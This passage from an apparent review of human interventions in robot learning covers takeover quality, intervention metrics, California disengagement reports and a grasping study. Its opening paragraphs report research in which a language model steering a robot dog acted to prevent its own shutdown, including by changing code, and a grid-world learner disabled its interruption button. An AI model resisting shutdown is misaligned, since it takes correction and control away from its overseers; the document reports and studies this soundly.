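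In the trained version of this test, the learner had to accept authorized shutdown requests and disable a second, unauthorized source of requests. Learners trained with the new scoring usually did both. Learners given standard training, extra rewards for accepting shutdown, or forced acceptance almost never did. In a fruit-picking task, large rewards for accepting shutdown worked about as well as the new scoring.

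Human judgement of the robot's behaviour may also help. In an earlier grid world from *Parenting* (2019), a learner rewarded for speed would learn to press a button that removed the risk of interruption, but a learner trained on a supervisor's preferences between clips of behaviour never learned to do this in 100 trials.

There is little evidence from physical robots. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a shutdown button. The model acted to prevent shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, for example by changing the code. It did so less often when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. However, the trials didn't train the model by stopping it, so they can't show what it would learn from being stopped. In a related software test, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation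 or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed one model's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish its task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority.

Results from robots that learned from interventions are somewhat reassuring. Luo and colleagues' arm learned to fit its peg with RLIF, and Yin and colleagues' robot hand succeeded at its tasks while needing fewer takeovers. But neither robot had an off switch it could disable, and neither experiment compared stops for mistakes with stops for unrelated reasons. Researchers could test the effect of unrelated stops by stopping a cup-handling arm at random times, but only while it works on one side of the table. If the arm starts to neglect the cups on that side, even though it handles them well, the stops have taught it the wrong lesson.

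## What makes an intervention constructive?

An intervention may save a cup without teaching the robot arm anything, or teach the arm a great deal even though the teacher breaks the cup. To call an intervention constructive, we therefore have to say which effect counts, the immediate outcome or the robot's learning, and what would have happened without the intervention.

### Two kinds of gain

A *constructive* intervention, as defined earlier, leaves the task or the robot's later skill better off than if the teacher had held back. Two differences make this exact, although neither the definition nor the formulas come from a published study:

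task gain = Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, robot's action)

learning gain = (later success rate with the intervention in the training data) − (later success rate without it).

Here s is the state in which the teacher steps in, and both Q-values assume that the robot follows its current policy afterwards. If the teacher takes over for 30 steps, the first Q-value covers all 30 of the teacher's movements. The later success rate is what the robot achieves without help. An intervention is constructive for the task if the task gain is positive, and constructive for learning if the learning gain is positive.

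Both gains are averages over possible outcomes, so a sensible takeover can still end with a broken cup. They also leave out the teacher's effort, c in the rule (p − q)L > c + V, so a constructive intervention isn't always worth making. If the teacher had held back, the log would have contained the rest of the robot's attempt, and the learning gain leaves out what some methods would have learned from it. This omission makes no difference for HG-DAgger, which stores only takeovers.

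The two gains can have opposite signs. Suppose a rescue raises the chance of saving this cup by 0.7, but the teacher's clumsy steering lowers the later success rate by 0.1 percentage points. Unless further training repairs the damage, the arm will lose an average of 0.7 extra cups over the next 700 attempts, which cancels the gain from the rescue. It is therefore better to report both gains than to give the intervention a single label.

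### Four cases with cups

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that the teacher's takeover is the only thing that differs between the two training sets.

| Case | What happens | Task gain | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rescue that also teaches | The cup tilts because the arm gripped its rim. The teacher sets it down and picks it up by the handle, which no earlier data show. The chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.9. | +0.7 | +2 points |
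| A rescue that teaches nothing | The teacher rights a tilting cup just as in fifty earlier takeovers. The chance of success again rises from 0.2 to 0.9. | +0.7 | 0 |
| A failed attempt that leaves useful data | The cup is already certain to fall. The teacher steers the gripper round to the handle, but too late. | 0 | +2 points |
| A needless takeover | The arm is about to grasp the handle from the left, with a 0.95 chance of success. The teacher grasps it from the right instead, with a 0.9 chance, and the cup reaches the shelf. | −0.05 | −1 point |

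The needless takeover does harm because it adds a second, different movement to the data for the same state. A simple policy may average the two, so that the arm misses the handle. A diffusion policy can represent both movements, so it might be affected less. Judging takeovers only by how the attempts ended would count this one as a success and the one that taught the arm about handles as a failure.

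### When stopping is constructive

Stopping the robot doesn't show it a better action. If the only reward is 1 for success, a stop that ends the attempt has a Q-value of 0, so its task gain can't be positive. A stop can help the task only if the Q-values also include a penalty for failure. With the earlier figures of 10 minutes lost to a broken glass and 3 to a reset, stopping the arm saves time on average if the glass had more than a 30% chance of breaking otherwise.

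If failures waste only time, needless stops quickly cancel the benefit of stopping them early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this for simulated robot arms with software that stops an attempt that seems to be failing and starts a new one. They assumed that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as long as a reset. One policy failed in 13.7% of attempts, always by running out of time. In 1,000 attempts, a perfect detector that stopped all 137 failures at the start would save as much time as about 31 resets take. A needless stop wastes as much time as about 1.1 to 1.3 resets, because the robot also has to repeat the attempt. Needlessly stopping 24 to 29 of the 863 good attempts, or about 3%, would use up the whole saving.

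A real detector, which counted the steps since the gripper had last moved noticeably, caught 88% of the failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. To be worthwhile, it could needlessly stop at most 1% of good attempts, but it stopped 7%. The simulated failures damaged nothing, and the limit would be much higher for an arm whose failures break glasses.

A stop can also be constructive for learning. Methods such as EIL and RLIF treat it as a sign that the robot was doing something wrong, and stopping early leaves time for more practice.

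### How good are people's corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on task gains. They asked eight people familiar with remote control of robots to supervise a simulated arm that was learning with the same method as HIL-SERL. Each person supervised three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs. The runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. Participants watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse, which moved the gripper in three directions and opened or closed it.

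To judge the corrections, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate reference policy for each task, with a reward only for success. This also gave them two functions: Q\*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then letting the reference policy finish the task, and V\*(s), the value of the state itself. If the reference policy is sure to succeed in n steps, the value is about γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, so a value can be converted into a number of steps. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from success is worth about 0.61, and one 158 steps away about 0.20.

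V\* tended to level off or fall before a takeover, reflecting the supervisors' habit of stepping in when progress had stalled. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not someone stepped in. A model based on progress over the last nine steps identified 61% of the interventions in unseen data, compared with 45% for a model based on single actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions that the progress model predicted actually happened, so stalled progress is far from a complete explanation. The study's protocol may also have encouraged this pattern, because participants' role was to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

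The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, while choosing between the two at random would pick the better action 50% of the time. When the values are converted into steps, the task would take an average of 3.16 times as long after a person's correction as after the best action in the same state, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations recorded in advance.

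Whole takeovers did somewhat better than this suggests. The researchers divided the number of steps by which a takeover shortened the remaining task by the number of steps it lasted. A 30-step takeover that brings the arm from 80 steps away from success to 65 scores 15/30 = 0.5, and an expert would score 1. Most takeovers (83.0%) scored below 1, so they made less progress than an expert would have, but only 30.1% scored below zero, which means they left the arm further from success than before.

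### What the reference values leave out

Q\* is calculated as if an expert reference policy takes over after the action, but without the correction, the learning robot would have stayed in control. Suppose the arm is pushing uselessly against the table, and the reference policy would need 50 steps to succeed from there. One more push adds only one step, so its Q\* is 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.60, almost the same as for the best action. But the learning robot might have kept pushing until time ran out. Comparing Q\* values can therefore greatly understate the task gain from freeing a stuck robot.

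The percentage of actions rated "better" also doesn't show how much better they are. If most differences are as small as in this example, slight errors in the learned values can change which action is rated better. The values may also be higher for actions that match the reference policy's own way of doing the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robots' final policies often preferred different actions from the ones people had shown, though both usually worked.

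The eight participants saw the arm only on a screen and had restricted controls, so people beside a real robot might do better or worse. None of these figures measures the learning gain, which depends on the training method as well as the correction.

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed a training method, Q-OIL, for corrections like these. It gives the robot a small bonus for each step under human control, so that the robot explores what the person did without having to copy it exactly. An ordinary Q-value would pass this bonus back to the mistake that caused the takeover. In the earlier log of the cup arm, the rim grip came 40 steps before a 30-step takeover. With a bonus of 0.025 per step and γ = 0.99, the bad grip would earn credit of

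0.025 × (0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁴¹ + … + 0.99⁶⁹) ≈ 0.44,

and the arm could learn to grip rims in order to get help. Q-OIL avoids this with two sets of Q-values. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first, so the bonus never spreads backwards. The policy follows the second set, with a light pull towards copying the corrections.

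The same clumsy takeover can be constructive with one training method and useless or harmful with another. In simulation, most methods, including HG-DAgger, learned well from a perfect teacher, but as the teacher got worse, Q-OIL's success fell less than that of the others. On a real two-armed robot with a human supervisor, Q-OIL learned to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined copying corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning never completed the task. Q-OIL also needed 17 takeovers instead of 36.

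### Ways to judge constructiveness in practice

Nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have to estimate one of the two gains indirectly.

| Method | What it estimates | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in simulation without the intervention | Task gain | An accurate simulator and many repeated runs | Errors in simulated objects and people |
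| Labels based on outcomes | Roughly, task gain | One success or failure label per attempt | Credits help that made no difference |
| Retraining without the intervention | Learning gain | Training and testing many policies | Undervalues interventions that duplicate each other |
| Expert coding of video | Either, as judged by eye | Hours of work by at least two coders | Hindsight, and shared beliefs about good teaching |

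### Replays and outcome labels

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, show how far replays and outcomes can disagree. Their simulated warehouse robot had a software supervisor that could make it wait, plan a new route or call a human. A language model made the first decisions, and those it repeated became fixed rules. After each drive, the software ran the drive again with one intervention removed, and gave that intervention a label:

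- *needed* if the robot now failed or arrived more than ten steps later;
- *unnecessary* if it arrived at about the same time;
- *harmful* if it arrived more than ten steps sooner, or succeeded where it had originally failed;
- *unclear* if it failed both times.

Early on, the language model taught the robot to wait whenever a pedestrian was ahead. A simpler test, which counted an intervention as good if the robot soon advanced by a metre, rated this rule as good almost every time, because the pedestrian walked on and the robot moved again. Replays showed that the robot hadn't needed to wait. After ten waits proved unnecessary or harmful, the software dropped the rule. Versions without replay kept it and ran out of time on some drives, for instance by waiting repeatedly for an obstacle that never moved.

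One replay is enough only if the simulation gives the same result each time. For arms whose movements vary, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted from each saved moment at least four times, which took 128,340 simulated continuations for 1,562 attempts. They found that the value of helping depends on the kind of help. Of 66 failed attempts by one policy, 14 contained a moment from which the arm had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on unaided. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object it was holding and backed away, the number rose to 33. For a weakened version of the policy on other tasks, the same script lowered the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failed attempts.

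*MAGMA-GEN* (2026) applies the same principle before training. The software restores the simulator and tests each suggested correction instead of assuming it is right.

Replaying real events is harder, because other people would have reacted differently. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what Waymo's self-driving cars would have done if their safety operators had not taken over. If a car slows for a pedestrian and the operator speeds it up again, a replay without the operator might show the car behind hitting it, although a real driver would have braked. The researchers therefore added models of how other road users avoid collisions. The simulated car touched nothing in more than 99.9% of cases, but this doesn't mean the operators were usually wrong, since only a tiny fraction of takeovers had to do with safety. The simulations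 predicted 29 contacts in 6.1 million miles, most of them minor. The researchers call such results "informative, but not definitive".

Labels based on outcomes need no simulator. RECAP, the method introduced in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), rates actions using people's labels of whole attempts as successes or failures, except that it counts every human correction as good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, also counts every correction as good, regardless of the network's own estimate. Teegavarapu and colleagues' results suggest that this rule mislabels many individual movements. RECAP still more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks, so rough labels can be good enough for training. They are much less suitable for deciding whether a particular person's help was constructive.

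### Retraining without the intervention

Researchers can measure the learning gain directly by training one policy with the intervention and one without it, then comparing them. However, a single takeover usually changes very little. Detecting a rise in success from 60% to 61%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding it, would take about 37,000 test attempts per policy. A rise from 60% to 70% would take only about 350 per policy. It is therefore more practical to leave out a whole batch, such as all of one teacher's takeovers, and to repeat the training several times because its results vary by chance.

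In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of each demonstration without retraining the policy. They run the trained policy and record which attempts succeed. For every action in these attempts, they calculate whether giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would have made the action more or less likely. A demonstration scores well if it encourages the actions in successful attempts and discourages those in failed ones. Some demonstrations hurt the policy even though all of them completed the task.

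The calculation takes a lot of computing time for large models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut it from about 8,055 GPU hours to 26 for 50 tasks. Both methods score whole demonstrations, but engineers could apply them to takeovers too. However, leaving out one item at a time can undervalue items that teach the same thing. If two takeovers both show the handle grip, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem worthless, although the arm needs at least one of them.

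### Sena and Howard's measures of teaching

An earlier attempt to measure teaching looked at what the robot could do after each demonstration. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, define two quantities:

efficacy = (required situations that the robot can handle) / (all required situations)

efficiency = efficacy / (number of demonstrations).

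If the cup arm must reach 20 places on the table and manages 15 after five demonstrations, its efficacy is 0.75 and its efficiency, the efficacy per demonstration, is 0.15. The learning gain is the change in efficacy after each demonstration, measured on a fixed set of tests. An *incorrect* demonstration lowers efficacy or fails to raise it. An *ambiguous* one barely changes efficacy because it resembles earlier demonstrations, like the fifty-first rescue of a tilting cup. *Undemonstrated states* are situations that the robot still can't handle when the teacher stops.

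In the first experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand. Their median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4% when a display showed them which starting points the robot would now succeed from. In the second, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught an arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 places. Efficiency averaged 12.8% without feedback during teaching, 15.3% when the workers chose which plants the robot should try, and 23.5% when the robot tried five well-spread plants after every demonstration. Workers in the last group gave 6 ambiguous demonstrations, compared with 54 in the group without feedback.

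The group with the highest efficiency also left the most undemonstrated states, 827 compared with 499 in the group without feedback. If these totals cover all 27 teaching sessions in each group, the robot couldn't handle about 31% of the tray in the first group and 18% in the second. Testing five plants each time took up much of the 15-minute session, and dividing by the number of demonstrations gives a higher score to a teacher who stops early. Efficacy is therefore the better guide to whether teaching was constructive. However, it requires a complete list of the situations the robot must handle, which Sena and Howard acknowledge is hard to obtain, and it doesn't measure whether an intervention saved the task under way.

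### Coding video

When there is neither a simulator nor time to retrain, people can watch recordings and judge each intervention against written criteria. At least two coders should work independently, and researchers should correct their agreement for chance, commonly with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose each coder calls 80% of interventions constructive. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. At a minute per correction, two coders would need a total of 65 hours to code the roughly 1,950 corrections in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

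Coders who know that a cup reached the shelf are likely to rate the takeover before it more favorably. Researchers can reduce this hindsight bias by ending the clip when the teacher steps in and asking coders how the attempt would have ended without help. It is even harder to judge by eye how much an intervention helps the robot learn. In Xu and colleagues' tests on six real-robot tasks, a policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 60.0% of attempts. Training on only the two thirds with the best estimated effect on the policy raised the success rate to 68.0%. Training on the same number chosen by experts' definition of quality lowered it to 47.3%, no better than choosing at random.

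High agreement doesn't prove that coders are right, since they may share a mistaken belief. Two people watching the warehouse robot might well agree that it was sensible to wait for every pedestrian. Researchers can check for this by including attempts where they know what would have happened without a correction, like those in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

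## How are interventions counted, and what do the counts miss?

Most experiments report some kind of intervention count, because counting requires only a log of who was in control. Researchers need a simulator, a round of retraining or many hours of video coding to judge whether an intervention was constructive. A count may reflect the robot's reliability, the teacher's workload or the teacher's habits, and two reasonable measures can rank the same two robots in opposite orders.

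### The common measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Interventions in a session | How often did someone step in? |
| Rate | Interventions per hour or per attempt | How often, given how much the robot did? |
| Share of human control | Time under human control / total time | How much of the work did the person do? |
| Mean time between interventions | Time the robot ran by itself / number of interventions | How long did the robot run before someone stepped in? |
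| Neglect tolerance | Time until an unattended robot's performance becomes unacceptable | How long can a person look away? |
| Fan-out | (Neglect tolerance + time per intervention) / time per intervention | How many robots can one person serve? |
| Return on human effort | Reward collected / human time, adjusted for the numbers of people and robots | How much does a group of robots achieve for the help it gets? |

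An intervention count needs to be reported relative to how far or how long the robot operated. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that left its autonomous mode five times, which could have happened over 10 miles or 10,000.

Counting interventions per hour can also lead to a different conclusion than counting them per attempt. Suppose the cup arm makes 30 attempts an hour and needs 6 takeovers. After more training, it works twice as fast and needs 9 takeovers in 60 attempts. Takeovers per hour have risen from 6 to 9, but takeovers per attempt have fallen from 0.2 to 0.15.

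The mean time between interventions depends on when people choose to step in, which may not be when the robot needs help. A nervous teacher may take over every 20 seconds from an arm that could safely run for a minute. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can run alone before its performance drops too far, so to measure it, researchers have to leave the robot alone and record when that happens.

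### Counting takeovers and timing them

Suppose two arms each work for ten minutes. Arm A needs twelve takeovers of 2 seconds, and arm B needs three of 60 seconds.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 12 | 3 |
| Takeovers per hour | 72 | 18 |
| Time under human control | 24 seconds (4%) | 180 seconds (30%) |
| Mean time between takeovers | 48 seconds | 140 seconds |

Arm B has fewer takeovers, but arm A has less total takeover time. Which arm is less work depends on how long it takes to change control, which LazyDAgger includes in its formula for the supervisor's burden. If the supervisor needs an extra s seconds to get ready for each takeover, the totals are 24 + 12s seconds for arm A and 180 + 3s seconds for arm B, so arm A is the greater burden when s exceeds about 17. Reporting both the number of takeovers and their total length lets readers make this calculation for their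 own situation.

### How many robots can one person serve?

Suppose a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. Each cycle lasts 60 seconds, and the person is busy for 10 of them, so

fan-out = (50 + 10) / 10 = 6.

One person could in principle keep six such robots going, by helping each in turn.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots never need help at the same moment. Suppose instead that the two times have the same averages but follow exponential distributions, as in the simplest queueing models. With six robots and one person, an average of about 4.0 robots are then working, 0.8 are receiving help and 1.2 are waiting for it. With perfect timing, five would be working, so waiting reduces output by about a fifth. The calculation also assumes that a robot can always wait safely, which isn't true of an arm that is losing its grip on a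 glass.

Fan-out also depends on how long a person needs to get ready. By the formula, one person could serve 25 robots like arm A, but only 3.3 like arm B. If each takeover requires another 10 seconds of preparation while the robot waits, these figures fall to 5 for arm A and 3 for arm B.

Fan-out doesn't measure how much the robots achieve. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed return on human effort for groups of robots that share one policy and learn from the same interventions:

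return on human effort = (M / N) × (total reward) / (1 + total human time).

The return is the expected value of (M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time), where M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and human time includes every time step that a person spends steering or resetting a robot. Suppose two people help ten robot arms shelve cups, with a reward of 1 per cup. If the arms shelve 500 cups with 999 steps of help, the return is 0.2 × 500 / 1,000 = 0.1. If 500 more steps of help raise the total to 600 cups, the return falls to 0.2 × 600 / 1,500 = 0.08.

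Hoque and colleagues used the measure to compare rules for assigning people to 100 simulated robots. Their best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. At first, this rule did not send people to reset robots that had fallen or dropped their object, because resets taught the shared policy nothing and took time away from steering, which did teach it.

A ratio like this favors giving no help if the robots can achieve anything alone. If nobody helped the ten cup arms and they shelved only 300 cups, the formula would give 0.2 × 300 / 1 = 60, hundreds of times the return with help. The ratio is therefore most useful for comparing schemes that use similar amounts of human time, or when reported alongside the total reward.

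### The opportunity to intervene

The more often a robot is about to fail, the more chances its supervisor has to correct it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people supervised either a competent or an incompetent robot arm for 64 attempts. We can estimate how much the robot's competence mattered by multiplying their average error rates by the number of attempts of each kind.

| Derived corrections per person | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
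|---|---|---|
| Of planned failures | 48 × 88.7% = 42.6 | 16 × 97.2% = 15.6 |
| Of planned successes | 16 × 2.0% = 0.3 | 48 × 9.8% = 4.7 |
| Total in 64 attempts | About 43 | About 20 |

These totals are approximate and were not reported by Wang and colleagues. With 30 people per robot, they add up to about 1,895 corrections, slightly fewer than the roughly 1,950 in the paper.

In total, people intervened about twice as often with the incompetent robot. But they were more likely to correct the competent one, both when a robot was about to fail and when it was about to succeed. The incompetent robot's total was higher only because it had three times as many failures to correct. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

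One remedy is to report a separate rate for each kind of opportunity, as Wang and colleagues did. Another is to apply both sets of rates to the same mix of attempts, as epidemiologists do when they compare death rates in a young and an old population. If each robot had planned 32 failures and 32 successes, the rates would give

- 32 × 0.887 + 32 × 0.020 ≈ 29 corrections for the incompetent robot
- 32 × 0.972 + 32 × 0.098 ≈ 34 corrections for the competent robot.

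This adjustment doesn't predict what would have happened with a different mix. People's readiness to intervene probably depended on how often they had seen the robot fail, so changing the mix would have changed the rates too.

In most experiments, the robot is really learning, and nobody knows how a corrected attempt would have ended without the correction. Researchers can still estimate the number of opportunities to intervene by regularly testing the robot without help. If it fails in 40% of unaided attempts, then 100 supervised attempts at that stage probably include about 40 failures that someone could correct. Thirty takeovers would then equal 0.75 takeovers per expected failure, but researchers can't tell from this ratio how many of the thirty were needed.

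A successful intervention also makes further interventions possible, because the attempt continues. After the teacher rescues a cup, the arm may need a second rescue near the shelf. If the teacher had let the cup fall, the attempt would have ended with no takeover in the log.

### Choices that change the count

To count interventions, researchers have to decide when one ends and the next begins. Suppose a person holds down a button to steer the arm from second 0 to 4, from 5 to 7 and from 15 to 17. That is three takeovers if each release of the button ends one, two if the software merges takeovers less than 2 seconds apart, and one if it merges those less than 10 seconds apart. The time under human control is 8 seconds without merging, but 17 if all three are merged and the gaps are included. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing only the first correction in each attempt,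 so pushing the arm three times in one attempt counted the same as pushing it once.

Counts should separate the help a robot requests from the interventions a teacher initiates. In ThriftyDAgger, for example, the number of requests depends heavily on the supervisor's budget for help and may hardly fall as the robot improves. A teacher who answers every request may have less reason to step in unasked, so a drop in teacher-initiated interventions could mean only that the robot has started asking first.

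The log should also record who was supervising and whether they were paying attention. A session may have no interventions because the robot made no mistakes or because the teacher wasn't watching. Experience matters too, since novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators in the tunnel experiment by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues. If a novice supervises the first version of a robot and an expert the second, the number of takeovers may fall even if the robot hasn't improved.

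Engineers often give a robot harder tasks as it gets better. An arm that moves on from plastic mugs to wine glasses may need more takeovers even though its policy has improved. Repeating a fixed set of test tasks at every stage separates changes in the policy from changes in task difficulty.

### Disengagement reports in California

All these problems affected the reports that California required from companies testing driverless cars. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a *disengagement* as a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology had detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Each annual report listed the circumstances of every disengagement, the type of road, and whether the technology, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. Companies also reported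 how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

*Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule left "immediate" control and "safe operation" undefined, so each company had to decide which takeovers to report. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the wording was too imprecise to produce uniform reports. Even the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule differently from its text, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the rule that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

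News coverage nevertheless treated the figures as a measure of progress. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) noted that Waymo had gone from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, but called disengagements a "messy" statistic because teams reported different things and roads differed in complexity. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) puts the lowest rate any company reported for 2019 at 76 disengagements per million miles, and gives an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for American cars in general. Disengagements were therefore a poor stand-in for crashes. If each one had prevented a crash, the test cars with the lowest rate would, without intervention, have crashed about 16 times as often as ordinary cars.

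The reports also gave companies bad incentives. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless". He explains that a company could improve its figures by driving many easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. It could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that drivers may also disengage less as they come to trust a car, so the rate could improve even if the software hasn't changed.

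Self-driving car companies tested on very different routes. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also tested in suburbs or on freeways. Arizona and Florida had become popular for testing partly because they didn't require companies to disclose intervention data.

The number of disengagements a company reports can depend heavily on where its cars drive. Suppose two companies use identical cars, which disengage once per 10,000 miles on freeways and once per 1,000 miles on city streets, and each company drives 100,000 miles. A company that drives 90% of its miles on freeways and the rest on city streets reports 9 + 10 = 19 disengagements, while one that does the reverse reports 1 + 90 = 91. The Californian reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so readers couldn't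 calculate a separate rate for each type.

The most mature cars also dropped out of the data, because companies didn't have to report disengagements once they had a permit for commercial service. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* attributes the drop mainly to Waymo's shift from testing to commercial service. When a company's best cars leave the test fleet, the fleet's average disengagement rate can rise even if no car drives worse.

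The reports could still show what kinds of trouble a company ran into, but the California DMV never meant them as a ranking. Its press release on the year to November 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), repeats that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the reports as an example of records that companies keep to comply with a rule but others mistake for an evaluation.

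### What California requires now

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, as the DMV announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replace disengagement reports, which the department concluded "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing driverless cars must report several things instead:

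- each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably
- each time a car without a driver becomes immobilized, with how long it stood there and how it got moving again
- the miles each car drove in autonomous mode
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour
- crashes.

The new monthly reports on malfunctions, immobilizations, miles and braking are required starting 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the requirement started on August 26, 2026.

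The new takeover count leaves out precautionary takeovers, so a company no longer looks worse for having cautious test drivers. Companies and other interested parties had asked for this change, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. Companies must report a malfunction even if a later simulation suggests it would have done no harm. But someone still has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or to an unusual manoeuvre by a working system.

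The braking measure depends much less on anyone's judgement. Braking counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can record this whether or not a person is on board. But hard braking isn't always a mistake, since a car should brake sharply for a child.

Counts of test drivers' takeovers miss the errors of cars that have no test driver. In late 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways after some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Regulators have to learn of such errors in other ways, such as from crash reports or the police, who have been able to issue notices for driverless cars' traffic violations since July 2026.

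### Supervision time in a construction study

Robotics researchers have begun to report in more detail how much human effort training takes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated arm to fit a window panel into a wall opening with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. An operator watched through the same two cameras as the robot and took over with a 3D mouse when the panel jammed or seemed about to. In one test the panel started on a rack, and in a harder one it lay on the ground in a random position.

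The researchers logged who was in control ten times a second and reported two measures. "Human effort" is the total time under human control, in minutes. The "intervention rate" is the share of steps under human control over the last 20 attempts, not the number of interventions per hour. They trained each version for three hours, then tested it in 100 attempts without help.

| Version | Human effort, rack | Success, rack | Human effort, ground | Success, ground |
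|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12 minutes | 100% | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Without an initial period of practice before training updates | 40 minutes | 90% | 28 minutes | 89% |
| Planning one step at a time instead of one second | 17 minutes | 53% | 35 minutes | 56% |
| Without takeovers | 0 minutes | 87% | 0 minutes | 76% |
| HIL-SERL | 20 minutes | 92% | 26 minutes | 82% |

Takeovers seem to have helped, since the full method did better with them than without. But the versions that received the most help were not the most successful. A robot that keeps jamming needs more help and also scores worse in the final test, so many minutes of help can be a sign of poor learning.

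In the rack test, the intervention rate fell from about 25% to near zero within half an hour, while success without help stayed at 95% or more. The unaided tests matter because the rate could also fall if the operator lost interest. Even at a rate near zero, takeovers can add up to a good deal of work. If the rate never exceeded 25%, takeovers in the first half hour totaled at most 7.5 minutes, so at least 4.5 of the 12 minutes of takeovers came later.

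Human effort in this sense leaves out most of the operator's time. The operator had to attend the whole three-hour session, ready to take over, so the full method and HIL-SERL each required 180 minutes of attendance, although their counted effort was 12 and 20 minutes respectively. The measure also leaves out the 50 demonstrations the operator recorded beforehand, so versions trained only on those demonstrations are listed with zero minutes of effort. Jin and colleagues also let the operator step in occasionally to show the robot a rare but instructive situation, and the total includes these takeovers as well as rescues.

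The same person supervised each version once. Jin and colleagues explain that repeated sessions would have mixed differences in training with changes in the operator's timing, tiredness and style. But one session per version has the same problem, because changes in the operator's patience from day to day could explain some of the difference between 12 and 20 minutes.

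## Can intervention counts show the effect of a robot's behaviour?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a robot that talks gets more help from its teachers than a silent one. They give each version (*behaviour condition*) to a different group of people and choose a quantity to compare (the *impact measure*). The number of times people step in unasked is an attractive choice because it records what people do rather than what they say about the robot. With enough people and a fair comparison, this count can show that the robot's behaviour affected its teachers, but not, by itself, whether the effect was good.

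### The NICO grasping study

In *Teaching NICO How to Grasp* (2020), Kerzel, Pekarek-Rosin and colleagues made this comparison with 24 people, 20 of whom had little or no experience with humanoid robots. NICO is a child-sized humanoid with three-fingered hands and lights in its face that form simple expressions. It collects its own training data in a cycle.

1. A person puts an object in NICO's hand.
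2. NICO places the object at a random spot on the table and stores the positions of its arm joints.
3. It lets go, moves its hand away and takes a picture.
4. It uses the stored joint positions to pick the object up again, then goes back to step 2.

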